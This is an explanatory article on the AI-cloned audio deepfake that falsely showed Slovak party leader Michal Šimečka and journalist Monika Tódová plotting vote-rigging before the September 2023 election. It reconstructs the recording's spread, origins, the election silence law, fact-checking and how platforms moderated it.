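# The deepfake audio of Michal Šimečka before Slovakia's September 2023 election

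## The election, the recording and the 48-hour silence period

Slovakia held an early parliamentary election on Saturday 30 September 2023. Two days before it, a recording lasting 2 minutes and 13 seconds began to spread on Telegram and Facebook. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia (PS), and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist, appeared to discuss how to rig the vote. They never had that conversation, and the recording was a deepfake. Deepfakes are audio, images or video in which AI makes a real person seem to say or do something they did not. Robert Fico's party Smer won the election with almost 23 percent of the vote, and PS came second with just under 18 percent.

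### Fico, Šimečka and Tódová

The election came early because the coalition that took office in 2020 had collapsed. It lost a confidence vote in December 2022, and a caretaker cabinet governed from May 2023, according to the pre-election assessment by ODIHR (2023), the election-observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Democracy Reporting International's *Parliamentary Elections in Slovakia and the Rule of Law* (2023) described a close race, with Smer narrowly ahead, between two front-runners with opposing views on the rule of law.

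Fico had been prime minister for ten of the twelve years before he resigned in 2018 amid protests over the murder of Ján Kuciak, a journalist investigating corruption. In 2023 he promised to stop military aid to Ukraine. Russian state television said that week that Smer also planned to veto Ukraine's entry into NATO and campaign against some EU sanctions on Russia, according to a translation by the International Press Institute (IPI). Šimečka wanted Slovakia to keep sending arms to Ukraine and stay an active member of the EU and NATO, and he promised to fight corruption.

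Tódová works for Denník N, an independent daily, and became known for reporting on corruption around Fico. Politicians she had exposed threatened her with criminal charges and sent social workers to check on her children, Ondřej Kundra writes in The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023). The International Press Institute's *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse* cites a count by the Ján Kuciak Investigative Centre in which she was the most attacked journalist in Slovakia in the months before the vote. A fake recording of her conspiring with Šimečka could therefore damage both him and a reporter who had spent years covering his main rival.

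ODIHR cited an Ipsos survey in which 53 percent of citizens thought the election could be rigged. People its staff met in June 2023 complained that some politicians were campaigning on unsupported claims of rigging.

### A cloned conversation

Voice cloning uses a model to produce speech in a particular person's voice from samples of it. The model has already learned from many speakers how words turn into sound, and the samples supply the person's own pitch, timbre, accent and pace. The user can then type a script for the software to read in that voice, or speak the lines and have the software swap in the other voice. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst at the Czech outlet investigace.cz, said it was impossible to tell how the makers of this recording had produced it.

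Voice samples were easy to find, since a party leader and a well-known journalist both have hours of recorded speech online. IPI presumes that the makers of the deepfake used such material. Six months after the election, OpenAI presented a program that could imitate a voice from 15 seconds of audio.

The makers set the audio to low-resolution photographs of Šimečka and Tódová and added subtitles. With still images, they did not have to match lips to words, and the result fit the pretence of a secretly taped conversation, which people expect to sound bad and have no video. The subtitles made the accusation clear wherever the audio was hard to follow. Tódová thought the result ridiculous, though she told the German newspaper taz that it sounded like her voice. Friends then wrote to her that university-educated colleagues had believed it.

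IPI has published a translated transcript in rough English, in which "tickets" almost certainly means ballots. It opens with the Tódová voice asking about arrangements for the ballots. The voice says that four polling stations in Bratislava are taken care of and that the Prešov region in the east is still being sorted out, then asks how many votes that will bring. The Šimečka voice says it cannot guess. It adds that turnout among "those people" is substantial, and that in isolated districts they are likely to vote for Fico and "the fascists".

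He then describes dealings the week before with people from "the settlements", the poor, segregated places where many Slovak Roma live. A *vajda*, or Roma community leader, has told him that his people already have practice. A garbled line about making "a train" probably refers to chain voting, in which each bribed voter casts a ballot that someone else has filled in and brings out an unused one as proof. This kind of vote buying is familiar enough in Slovakia that the National Council of the Slovak Republic's *Zákon o volebnej kampani* (2014), the Election Campaign Act, sets a fine of €300 to €3,000 for promising a voter money or gifts in return for an uncast ballot.

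The Šimečka voice goes on to say that the last attempt was a shambles but that there is a better budget this time. When the Tódová voice worries that somebody will again throw ballots straight into the box, the Šimečka voice answers that the matter is settled.

The second half concerns her reward. She asks whether it is true that she will happen to win a raffle. He replies that a third person, whose name IPI removed, is providing all the rewards. The number of seats won will determine how much she gets and how it reaches her so that nobody can call it a bribe. She worries about eavesdroppers. He calls her paranoid and tells her that she risks probation at most, and otherwise only her credibility and her job. The recording breaks off when he takes another call.

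Together, these details amount to an entirely false allegation of electoral fraud and bribery against a candidate for prime minister, including named regions, a method and a paid accomplice.

### What the silence period forbids

The recording appeared after campaigning had legally ended, during the silence period, or moratorium, that Slovakia has before every election. The Act restricts considerably less than accounts of this case usually suggest. They say the forgers released the recording when nobody could respond, and Kundra wrote in The Dial that neither the media nor the government could publish specific statements about the deepfake.

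Accounts differ on when the silence began, but under the Slovak text of the law in force in spring 2022, it began at midnight between Wednesday 27 and Thursday 28 September. Under that text, the 48 hours are counted back from the *day* of the election, a Saturday, which began at midnight. Bednárik, in *Moratorium begins today at midnight*, gave the same hour on Slovak public radio, citing the Interior Ministry, and ODIHR also put the end of the campaign at 48 hours before election day. IPI, however, puts the start on Thursday morning, at 10.43 in one passage. For the municipal elections of 2018, The Slovak Spectator's *Municipal elections* (2018) gave 7 a.m. on the Thursday, which is 48 hours before polling stations open. In an English translation of the law on the website of Mexico's electoral court, Tribunal Electoral's *Act on Election Campaign*, the 48 hours are also counted back from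 "the commencement of elections".

The restrictions also last longer than 48 hours, because they continue until voting ends on election day. In 2023 voting ended at 10.45 p.m. on Saturday, after an interruption at one polling station in Považská Bystrica delayed the close, so the silence lasted almost 71 hours. The recording reached a public Telegram channel just after noon on Thursday, about twelve hours into the silence period.

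The National Council's Act imposes several separate bans for this time:

- **Parties and candidates** may not campaign. The Act defines campaigning as activity "for which payment is usually made" and which promotes a contestant or works against one. A party that breaks the ban faces a fine of €30,000 to €300,000.
- **Radio, television, on-demand video services, print publications and news agencies** may not publish information about contestants "in their favour or to their detriment". Publishers and agencies risk €1,000 to €10,000. The ban does not apply to "broadcasting via the internet".
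- **Nobody** may publish the results of opinion polls.
- **Private individuals** may not act for or against a party in a publicly accessible place, for instance by making speeches or putting up posters. The fine runs from €300 to €30,000.

A later version of the Act, from August 2022, probably governed the 2023 election. The clause that ends the campaign seems to have stayed the same, since MEMO 98 (2024), a Slovak group that monitors elections and the media, quoted it in identical words.

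Whether an online post breaks the silence depends on the phrase about payment. On election day, Slovakia's election commission, the Štátna komisia pre voľby a kontrolu financovania politických strán, dealt with complaints about videos and posts put online during the silence. It held that neither a free video on an internet platform nor a free post on a social network breaks the law, according to its resolutions from that meeting, *Uznesenia zo 42. zasadnutia Štátnej komisie* (2023). This was settled practice. TASR's *Posts about Election on Social Networks Don't Violate Moratorium* reported that the commission's chairman had given the same test during the March 2016 election, which was whether people usually pay for that kind of content. At the same 2023 meeting, the commission fined a regional candidate €1,500 over a sponsored Facebook post, which counted as an advertisement and was still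 running two days before the regional elections of October 2022.

Šimečka and his party could call the recording a fake on Facebook, provided they did not pay to promote their posts. He and Tódová immediately denied that the recording was genuine.

Newspapers faced more legal risk. A report that clears a candidate of fraud is arguably information in his favour, so a careful editor might have kept it out of Friday's print edition. Newspapers had more freedom online, although the exemption covers "broadcasting" and it is unclear from the Act whether that includes written articles. Denník N posted on Thursday afternoon, without waiting for a ruling, that the recording was a hoax.

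The media ban does not apply to the police, and a factual warning about a forgery seems unlikely to count as campaigning. That afternoon the police published a vague warning about manipulative videos and recordings connected with the election. Nothing in the Act required them to leave out the names, so they more likely did so out of caution than because of the law.

That caution had some basis, because the limits of the silence period are not clear. The Supreme Administrative Court of the Slovak Republic's *SMS messages and social media messages addressed to voters* records that in June 2025 a court found that a candidate for mayor in the village of Štefanovce had broken the silence period by sending voters text messages and messages on a social network, though not seriously enough to affect the result. A candidate's messages to voters differ from a denial of a forgery, but a lawyer advising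 a party or a ministry in 2023 could not have promised that all unpaid communication was allowed.

The silence period hindered the response by restricting television, radio and print. ODIHR noted that television was the most popular source of political information in Slovakia. People could still share both the recording and the denials on social networks, and under the commission's interpretation, posting the recording for free did not break the silence. When the news agency AFP complained to the commission about suspected false videos online, the commission said it knew of no manipulation in any polling district and referred the rest of the complaint to law enforcement.

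Ladislav Orosz, who chaired the commission in 2023, has since listed whether to keep or abolish the silence period as one of the dilemmas facing legislators. He also names deepfakes as one of the things that make campaign rules harder to enforce. Both points appear in a volume of conference papers, Orosz and Makaturová's *Právna regulácia volebnej kampane a jej uplatňovanie vo volebnej praxi* (2025).

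### Other cloned voices in the same campaign

The recording was not the only AI voice clip that Slovaks heard that month. On 29 September, the day before the vote, the research group Reset reported on several that were circulating on Facebook, Instagram and Telegram, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trolls in Slovakian Election Tap AI Deepfakes to Spread Disinfo* (2023). The known clips from the campaign include these:

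- A fake endorsement in the voice of President Zuzana Čaputová, a former member of PS.
- Two videos from the far-right party Republika, with disclaimers that came only late in each video.
- A clip from the last days before the vote in which Šimečka "announces" that beer will become dearer. Levine and Savoia, in *Slovakia's election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger*, attribute the posting to Republika. Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation attacks for PS, remembered it as a promise to raise the tax on beer, and thought it would drive people to the polls to prevent that.

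Viewers who watched Republika's two videos all the way through learned that the voices were artificial, but the recording of Šimečka and Tódová carried no disclaimer. It was also harder to rebut than the beer clip. A politician can answer a false report about beer prices by restating his policy, which voters can check against his programme. The recording purported to reveal a crime he was committing in secret, which he couldn't disprove by pointing to his programme, and a guilty man would have denied it too. It also came out when the broadcasters and newspapers that might have examined the charge had a legal reason to hesitate.

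## How the recording spread, and what is known of its origin

The earliest known public copy of the recording appeared at 12.05 p.m. on Thursday 28 September on the Telegram channel of Štefan Harabin, a retired judge and pro-Russian politician. About three hours later Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted the recording on Facebook, where most of its known audience saw it. Harabin had forwarded it from a hidden account called "Gabika Ha". Nobody has traced it further back or publicly identified who made it.

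Most of what is known about that day comes from two reconstructions. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) traced the recording's spread for the Ján Kuciak Investigative Centre (ICJK) in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, and the International Press Institute later published a timeline based on work with taz. The two agree on how the recording moved between platforms, but their times for a Russian intelligence statement that morning are hard to reconcile.

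### From Telegram to Facebook

Harabin is a former president of the Supreme Court and was justice minister under Fico. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine, he wrote on Facebook that he would do "exactly the same as Putin". More than 10,000 people followed his Telegram channel, according to The Dial.

When ICJK phoned Harabin about the post, he said he did not remember sharing anything like that. He hung up when asked whether "Gabika Ha" was his wife, Gabriela Harabinová. In March 2024, the month Harabin ran for president, taz asked his spokesman about the post. The spokesman called it Harabin's "private decision" and said he could not add anything. His answer suggests that Harabin chose to share the post, which Harabin himself had not admitted. Harabin then cancelled an interview he had agreed to.

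Marček helped found the political groups that later became the parties Sme Rodina and Republika, and both expelled him. In 2018, while still a member of parliament, he travelled to Russian-occupied Crimea and said that it "is, was and will be Russian". He posted the recording on his two personal Facebook accounts at about 3 p.m., commenting that he had no doubt it was real, that PS was finished and that the police would soon be coming.

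When ICJK asked Marček where he had found the recording, he said that he gets about 300 messages and emails, picks what he likes and posts it. He did not answer when asked whether he thought the recording was credible, and it was still on his profile when Kőváry Sólymos published her article in November. His account is believable because before the election he had also shared a video that supposedly showed American soldiers in Bratislava, and AFP's fact-checkers found that they were Italians helping to protect Slovak airspace. If he does choose his posts this way, almost anyone could have sent him the recording.

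Harabin and Marček moved in the same circles. After the election, they protested together outside the presidential palace over President Čaputová's refusal to appoint a minister. But nobody has shown that Marček got the recording from Harabin or that they planned their posts together.

By 4 p.m. the recording was also on TikTok and circulating on mailing lists, according to the International Press Institute. The Interior Ministry's Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats, which monitored disinformation about the election, found that it spread through several Slovak Telegram groups and channels, and from there to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. It also reached Instagram. Some chain emails included a transcript.

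### How many people it reached

The published figures range from 13,000 to "hundreds of thousands", mainly because they measure different things. The largest comes from Daniel Milo, who headed the Interior Ministry's centre at the time. He gave it to CNN in early 2024, according to Devine, O'Sullivan and Lyngaas's *A fake recording of a candidate saying he'd rigged the election*. The Facebook and Instagram totals come from Robert Barca, the AFP fact-checker who examined the recording for Meta.

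| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Over 13,000 | Views of Harabin's Telegram post, which users also shared almost 500 times | Telegram's own statistics, in Kőváry Sólymos |
| About 50,000 | Views through Marček's Facebook posts, with 3,236 reshares | Platform statistics, in Kőváry Sólymos |
| Over 100,000 | Views on Facebook as a whole | Barca, in Kőváry Sólymos and The Dial |
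| 30,000 | Views of one viral Instagram post | Barca, in Kőváry Sólymos |
| Over 5,000 | Reshares in total | Estimate by the Interior Ministry's centre |
| "Hundreds of thousands" | People who saw posts containing the recording | Milo's estimate, in Devine and colleagues |

These figures overlap, so adding them together would not give the number of people reached. Marček's 50,000 views are presumably part of Barca's 100,000, and someone who saw the recording on Telegram may have seen it again on Facebook. Kőváry Sólymos reports Barca's total as views, while The Dial reports it as 100,000 people. Views are the safer reading, since one person can account for several. Facebook had about 3.5 million users in Slovakia, so even if each of the 100,000 views came from a different person, the recording would have reached about 3 percent of them.

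Some of the views may also date from after the vote. Harabin's and Marček's posts were still online when Kőváry Sólymos published the figures in November, and she gives no separate count for the two days before the election.

Milo's estimate is considerably higher than the counted views. He may well be right, because much of the spread could not be counted, but he gave no breakdown that would let anyone check the figure. "What we caught was just the tip of the iceberg," he told The Dial, because his centre had no access to closed groups. Email has no public view counter either. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) argues more generally that the reach of false content becomes hard to estimate once it moves from social networks to encrypted messaging apps, so a low public count is poor evidence of a small audience.

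ICJK ran into this problem when it searched Facebook with CrowdTangle, Meta's tool at the time for tracking public posts. For the last week of September, the search found only 47 posts containing "Tódová" or "wiretap", and 20 of them concerned the recording. Kőváry Sólymos counts 13 that shared it and 8 that debunked it. These add up to 21, so presumably one post did both or one of the numbers is slightly off.

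That is a small result for a recording with more than 100,000 views, but CrowdTangle covered only pages, public groups and verified profiles. Barca said the recording spread mainly through personal accounts, as most viral false content on Facebook does. The search also relied on keywords, so it could miss posts that contained the video without any text. Some pages and groups may have deleted their copies after users pointed out that the recording was fake, before ICJK ran its search.

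Women Press Freedom's *Slovakia* (2023), an alert from a group that supports women journalists, later presented the number misleadingly, reporting that the clip "appeared in 20 Facebook page posts". Several of those posts were debunking the clip, and the number was never an estimate of how many copies existed.

### Where the trail ends

Telegram can show where a forwarded message came from. A researcher can follow a message back to a group, but if the source is a hidden personal profile, as "Gabika Ha" was, only the name is visible. The data analyst Josef Šlerka told Kőváry Sólymos that "we can't identify patient zero". He added that Telegram offers no way to search for video content, and that the specialised tools for it are complicated and expensive.

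Harabin had forwarded material from the "Gabika Ha" account to his channel 27 times, starting in July 2021. On 9 September 2023 he shared its photographs of him meeting supporters at a festival in Banská Štiavnica, and whoever took them seems to have accompanied him all day. The account's owner was therefore probably someone close to him. The account's name resembles his wife's, but nobody has confirmed that it was hers. No one answered when ICJK called the account through the app, and it has since disappeared.

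Even confirming the account owner's name would not establish who made the recording. The Interior Ministry's centre also found that the recording first appeared on Telegram on the "Gabika Ha" account, but neither the centre nor ICJK could see private chats and closed groups. The account's owner could have received the file there and passed it on, as Harabin did.

Telegram preserves more of a file's metadata, the technical information stored with it, than most platforms do, but the only useful detail here was a creation time. The International Press Institute gives it as 10.04 a.m. on 28 September, two hours before Harabin's post. That time applies only to this video file, and someone could have written the script and cloned the voices days earlier.

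The hour is also in some doubt. The common MP4 video format stores creation times in universal time, which was two hours behind Bratislava that month, and neither reconstruction states whether the time was converted to local time. If it wasn't, the file dates from 12.04 p.m., one minute before Harabin posted it, and the stamp may only record when an app compressed the video for sending.

### The question of Russian involvement

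The main reason to suspect Russia is a statement that its foreign intelligence service, the SVR, published on its website that same morning. In it, the SVR's director, Sergei Naryshkin, accused the United States of telling its allies to work with Slovak business and political circles to "ensure the voting results demanded by the Americans" (translation from Reuters' *Slovakia protests at Russian pre-election comment, summons envoy*). He called PS an American proxy, named Šimečka, and spoke of blackmail and bribery. The Slovak foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador on 2 October and called the statement deliberate disinformation and interference in the election, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Foreign Ministry summons Russian ambassador over Russia’s interference in Slovak election* (2023). The embassy rejected the accusation.

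Within a few hours of each other, a Russian intelligence chief and an anonymous forger accused the same party of rigging the election. How to interpret this depends partly on who went first, and the sources disagree about that. The Dial puts the SVR statement two hours after Harabin's post. According to Kőváry Sólymos, RIA Novosti, a news agency owned by the Russian state, reported on it at 11.43 "local time", but she does not specify where. The International Press Institute identifies this as Moscow time, but converts it to 10.43 a.m. in Bratislava in one passage and 9.43 in another.

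The correct conversion is 10.43. Moscow is two hours ahead of Bratislava in winter but only one hour ahead in September, which probably explains the other figure. The Dial's order must be wrong, since RIA Novosti had reported the statement well before Harabin posted anything at 12.05. The likely sequence on Thursday, in Bratislava time, is:

- **10.04 a.m.** Someone creates the video file, if the time in the metadata is local.
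- **10.43 a.m.** RIA Novosti reports the SVR statement, which the SVR itself published at some unknown earlier time.
- **12.05 p.m.** Harabin forwards the recording.
- **About 3 p.m.** Marček posts it on Facebook.

Naryshkin therefore could not have been reacting to Harabin's post, but this does not show that he knew the recording was coming. If the file time is local, the forgers had their video ready before RIA Novosti's report, though they could have seen the statement on the SVR's site. If it is universal time, they had more than an hour to react to the news. Either order is consistent with both coordination and coincidence.

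The similarity between the two messages is also weaker evidence than it seems. Smer and Republika had already used the theme of a rigged election in their campaigns. Milo's centre had been finding attempts to undermine trust in the vote since the beginning of 2023, including calls for people to go to polling stations and count the ballots themselves. A Slovak forger could therefore have chosen the subject without a suggestion from Moscow. Naryshkin's story was also about American pressure, while the voices in the recording talk about buying votes in Roma settlements and never mention the United States.

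Harabin, the first person to spread the recording in public, appeared on Russian state television a day later. In a report on the Slovak election broadcast by Rossiya 1 on Friday evening, he said there were many signs of manipulation. He claimed that the statistics office had a contract with the Slovak security company ESET and that ESET officially cooperated with the CIA. ESET had denied cooperating with the CIA when the same accusation came from Moscow in 2018. Harabin does not mention the recording in the translated transcript, and it is unclear whether the interview took place before or after he posted it. His appearance shows that Russian television found him useful, but it is not evidence that anyone in Russia sent him the file.

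Russia was apparently trying to influence the election by other means. In mid-September Slovakia expelled an employee of the Russian embassy's trade mission. The foreign minister later said the man was a spy with a network of collaborators who had tried to influence public opinion before the vote. Diko and Kőváry Sólymos (2024), in *The Spy Who Influenced Me*, identified him as Kirill Lomov and reported that he probably worked for the SVR, partly because one of his registered addresses was an SVR housing facility in Moscow. This makes Russian involvement in the recording more plausible, but they found no link between Lomov and the recording, and he had to leave Slovakia about two weeks before it appeared.

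Milo's position became firmer over time. In autumn 2023 he told Denník N that the recording and the SVR statement shared features but that his centre could not prove a connection. To The Dial he described Russian involvement as a working hypothesis, adding that he would have done it this way if he were a Russian operative. By early 2024, after leaving the ministry, he told Devine and colleagues that he believed the recording was "part of a wider influence campaign by Russia". He pointed to the pro-Russian politicians behind some of the earliest posts and to the Russian statement on the same day. Both were already public when he said he could not prove a link, so this seems to be a change in his judgement more than a new finding.

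Jānis Sārts, director of the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia, told CNN that the recording and the statement by the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, promoted the same false narrative, but that there was no known evidence that the recording came from Russia. The SVR did not respond to CNN's request for comment. It is still reasonable to suspect a Russian operation, but a local forger with political motives would also explain the facts.

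### Tódová's criminal complaint

Tódová filed a criminal complaint for defamation and harm to the rights of others, with help from the journalist-protection platform Safe.Journalism.SK, according to IPI's *Slovakia*. A police investigation could go further than the journalists did, for instance by seeking account records from Telegram or questioning Harabin under oath.

The prosecutor refused to investigate on 9 January 2024, according to the International Press Institute. Tódová told taz that the stated reason was the lack of a recognisable criminal offence. That is surprising, since the forgers had faked her voice in a conversation about taking a bribe.

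The decision seems to have changed within two months. Women Press Freedom reported that the prosecutor was investigating after all and that Tódová testified on 6 March 2024, but did not explain the reversal. By December 2026 there seems to have been no public report of a charge, a named suspect or a decision to close the case.

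## How it was exposed, and what Meta and other platforms did

Nobody has established who made the recording, but fact-checkers concluded that it was fake less than ten hours after Harabin posted it. They relied mostly on listening to it. Robert Barca, who examined the recording for AFP, told Kőváry Sólymos that he knew of no affordable and reliable way to detect AI-generated audio. Michael Colborne of the investigative group Bellingcat told her much the same about all AI content.

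### How the fact-checkers decided

Šimečka called the recording a "colossal, evident piece of nonsense" on X and accused his opponents of making another fake video with an AI voice, according to ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023). Matúš Kostolný, the editor-in-chief of Denník N, wrote that the recording had his colleague's voice speaking "in made-up sentences". These denials could persuade people who already trusted the politician or the newspaper, but AFP needed evidence that anyone could check.

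Barca listed timestamped passages where the intonation and melody sounded unnatural. He then consulted outside experts on technology, social platforms and hybrid threats. The Dial describes similar flaws: the Tódová voice leaves sentences unfinished, its intonation is sometimes off, and it pauses unnaturally before answering. Daniel Milo's centre at the Interior Ministry also judged the recording artificial from the two voices' tempo and manner of speaking. The Council for Media Services, Slovakia's media regulator, reached the same conclusion separately.

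A list of times lets any listener replay those seconds and judge them. But odd pauses and intonation are signs of manipulation in general, since splicing genuine speech can also produce them. Simple splicing is unlikely here because it would have required old recordings in which Šimečka and Tódová talked about bribes and settled polling stations. The outside experts reduced the risk that Barca was hearing what he expected, although their copy of the audio was no better than his.

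AFP's verdict was cautious. It wrote that the recording had "several anomalies" and unnatural voices, and that no existing tool could identify AI content with absolute certainty. Its headline attributed "numerous signs of manipulation" to experts. A month later, the *Fact-checking Summary* (2023) from CEDMO, a Central European network that includes AFP and the Slovak fact-checking group Demagog, reported that both organisations said AI had generated the recording. AI very probably did generate it, but AFP's wording on the night was less definite.

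In the beer clip, the Šimečka voice announced that beer prices would rise by 70 to 100 percent, according to the AI Incident Database's *Deepfake Recordings Allegedly Influence Slovakian Election*. Demagog used a wider set of methods to check this clip. It looked for the first post, consulted experts and tried a classifier from ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice-cloning software.

Finding the first post can show who published a clip and whether that person could plausibly have obtained a genuine recording, but not how the audio was made. For the vote-rigging recording, the search ended at a hidden Telegram account. ElevenLabs built its classifier to recognise audio made with its own software. A positive result would be good evidence that a clip was AI-generated and would point to ElevenLabs' software, but a negative result would mean little, since the forger could have used another company's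 program or degraded the sound.

Josef Šlerka was confident that the recording was not authentic, but he could not determine from this evidence how the makers had produced it. They could have made an audio file with the target's voice by typing a script or by having software replace an actor's voice, and Šlerka had only a poor-quality video to examine. The delayed replies could mean that software generated each line separately and an editor then joined them, or that an actor recorded the two parts one after the other. The Dial's description of a file "crudely cobbled together from other audio and video recordings" is therefore more specific than the evidence allows.

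### How far to trust an ear or a detector

Later research suggests that AFP was right to consult several people, because an ordinary listener's verdict is weak evidence. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 participants, who heard genuine speech and fakes from 138 speech-generation systems. They correctly identified 71.2 percent of the fakes but also called 35.9 percent of the genuine clips fake. A verdict of "fake" was thus only about twice as likely for a fake clip as for a genuine one, so someone who initially thought a clip equally likely to be either should, after hearing one such verdict, put the odds that it is fake at roughly two to one.

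Unlike those participants, fact-checkers can replay a clip, compare it with known speeches and ask what the speakers were doing at the time. Even so, the study supports Colborne's worry in 2023 that people would dismiss genuine material as AI without proof. In an earlier round, in 2021, participants had recognised 72.7 percent of the genuine clips. Accuracy on fakes barely changed between the two rounds, so the main difference was that participants had become more suspicious of real voices.

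An automatic detector did much better in the same study, with 94.5 percent accuracy. If it erred equally often on real and fake clips, a fake clip would be about 17 times as likely as a real one to be labeled fake. That accuracy would have helped fact-checkers in 2023, provided it held for a file from Telegram.

An automated detector might not have identified the recording as fake. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that the AUC of leading audio detectors fell by about half when researchers moved them from laboratory collections to deepfakes that had circulated in 2024. AUC measures how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine clips, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Detectors can learn the quirks of the recordings in their training data and then fail on other recordings. Most of the research has also used neutral speech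 read aloud, whereas the Slovak recording imitates a furtive conversation with poor sound quality. A high score from a detector would have strengthened AFP's case, but a low score would not have been enough to treat the recording as genuine.

### Did the silence period prevent a rebuttal?

The times of the responses only partly support a common explanation of the case, that the silence period maximised the recording's impact by limiting what parties and media could say. This explanation also appears in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The International Press Institute is the source for most of the times, and Kőváry Sólymos is the source for when AFP began its check.

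| Thursday 28 September | Response | Time since Harabin's Telegram post | Time since Marček's Facebook post |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3.20 p.m. | A Facebook user sends Tódová the link | 3 h 15 min | 15 min |
| 3.45 p.m. | AFP starts checking | 3 h 40 min | 40 min |
| 3.58 p.m. | Denník N posts that the video is a hoax | 3 h 53 min | 53 min |
| 4.41 p.m. | Police warn of manipulative videos and recordings | 4 h 36 min | 1 h 36 min |
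| 9.51 p.m. | AFP publishes its analysis | 9 h 46 min | 6 h 46 min |
| 10.47 p.m. | Denník N publishes a longer rebuttal | 10 h 42 min | 7 h 42 min |

Tódová told The Dial that a fan sent her the recording the day before the election, which was a Friday. The Thursday time must be more accurate, because her newspaper had already called the recording a hoax by Thursday afternoon.

Marček's post brought the recording its largest known audience, and Denník N responded within an hour. The two longest delays had little to do with the law and would have happened in an ordinary week of the campaign. The recording had been on Telegram for more than three hours before anyone alerted Tódová, and AFP then took six hours to examine the audio, consult experts and write up the result.

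Officials were vaguer. According to ANSA, the police urged citizens to be alert and not to let interest groups exploit them through lies, but someone who had just heard the recording could not tell from this warning that it was the fake the police meant. The Dial reports that the authorities could say only that the fake concerned the chairman of one of the parties. But Denník N's longer rebuttal that evening included a statement from Milo on behalf of the Interior Ministry, so a state official was on record about this particular recording some 32 hours before polling stations opened.

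The silence period did reduce repetition by the media with the largest audiences. Online coverage continued on Friday, and at 5.31 p.m. Slovak time Bloomberg Law carried an English report describing the recording. But a voter who relied on television could have received the recording by email and never seen a correction. Nobody seems to have measured how many people who heard the recording also saw a rebuttal. Denník N's readers were probably among those least likely to believe the recording.

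### Who alerted the platforms, and what they did

Denník N reported the recording to the police, who passed the matter to Milo's centre. Milo urged the platforms to delete or flag the recording. The Council for Media Services consulted him and did its own investigation, then made the same request to Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok. Šimečka's team also complained to the platforms. AFP began its check after a tip from what Barca called the expert community. He said Meta had not alerted AFP.

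The platforms responded differently:

- **TikTok** deleted copies, according to Milo, and The Dial reports that it was the first platform to act.
- **YouTube** also deleted copies, though probably not all of them for good. The International Press Institute's case study, written in 2024, links to the video on YouTube.
- **Facebook** deleted some copies, marked others as false and left others untouched, as Milo told Devine and colleagues. Marček's post received a label and stayed online.
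- **Telegram** left the recording up.

Kőváry Sólymos writes more simply that Facebook, YouTube and TikTok blocked or deleted the content after the Council's request. But she also found that Marček's post was still on Facebook in November, which fits Milo's account better. Women Press Freedom reports that a request to Meta to remove the clip went unanswered. That could also be true, since several people and institutions complained separately.

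The Dial's time for TikTok's action is harder to accept. It says TikTok acted in the early afternoon and Meta made its first blocks in the late evening. If both times refer to Thursday, TikTok acted at about the time Tódová first heard of the recording, and before the International Press Institute's timeline has it spreading on TikTok at 4 p.m. The Dial also writes that the Council contacted the platforms "roughly three hours later", but doesn't make clear what it is counting from. Three hours after Harabin's post would be just after 3 p.m., and three hours after Marček's about 6 p.m. The later time fits the rest of the day's events better.

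Earlier that week, users had reported Republika's two videos with cloned voices to Facebook and YouTube, and neither company replied within 48 hours, according to Euractiv's *Progressive Slovakia becomes target of AI misinformation, tops polls* (2023). YouTube eventually removed the videos. Meta reportedly left them up after a review because they carried a disclaimer and it considered them satire. At that pace, a complaint made on Thursday afternoon about the Šimečka recording would have gone unanswered until Saturday afternoon, when voting was under way.

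Ján Hargaš of PS told the International Press Institute that blocking a video on one platform did not stop it from circulating on the next. "The damage is done within a few hours; the reaction takes days," he said. The main reactions to this recording took hours rather than days, but it did move between platforms as he described.

### The gap in Meta's policy

Meta had two separate ways of dealing with a fake in 2023. Its manipulated-media policy allowed it to remove a video outright if several conditions held together:

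- Someone had edited or synthesised the video in a way that an average person would not notice.
- The result would probably mislead viewers into thinking that a person in it had said words they never said.
- AI had merged, replaced or superimposed content on the video so that it looked authentic.

The policy exempted parody and satire and had no equivalent rule for audio. Women Press Freedom concluded that this was why the recording could circulate.

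That explanation is a little too simple, because the file people shared was a video. It showed ordinary photographs with subtitles, over a soundtrack in which AI made two people say things they had not said. A moderator who read the conditions literally could have argued that the cloned speech was AI content superimposed on a video. But nobody had animated the photographs, and Meta had written the rule with altered footage in mind. The wording allows both readings, though it would be odd if Meta could remove the cloned conversation when it played over moving pictures but not over still ones, since the deception is entirely in the voices.

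Facebook deleted some copies of the recording. If Meta thought that its policy did not cover the recording, it presumably removed those copies for another reason, such as a different rule or the Slovak authorities' request. Meta told Devine and colleagues in a statement that it removes content that violates its policies, but did not explain why some copies had no label.

For posts that stayed up, Meta relied on fact-check labels. AFP flagged specific posts in Meta's internal system, rated them false and attached a link to its article. Meta defended this approach by saying that its independent fact-checkers also rate AI-generated content and that "we label it and down-rank it in feed so fewer people see it". Labels have the advantage that users who see the post also see the correction, but someone has to find the post and finish the check first. The recording spread mainly through personal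 accounts, which are hard to search, and this may be why some copies were missed.

AFP published its analysis almost seven hours after Marček's post, so the post had no label on Thursday afternoon or for most of that evening. The analysis still appeared about 33 hours before voting began. How much the label helped depends on how many of the views came on Friday, and the published totals do not separate views by day.

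### Meta's rules since 2023

In February 2024, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, called the company's manipulated-media policy incoherent. The case concerned a video of US President Joe Biden placing a voting sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest, which someone had edited to make it look as if he were touching her inappropriately. The Board agreed that the policy did not require Meta to remove the video, because the editor had not used AI and the video misrepresented Biden's actions rather than his words. Among other changes, the Board recommended that Meta extend the policy to audio and label fakes instead of removing them when they broke no other rule.

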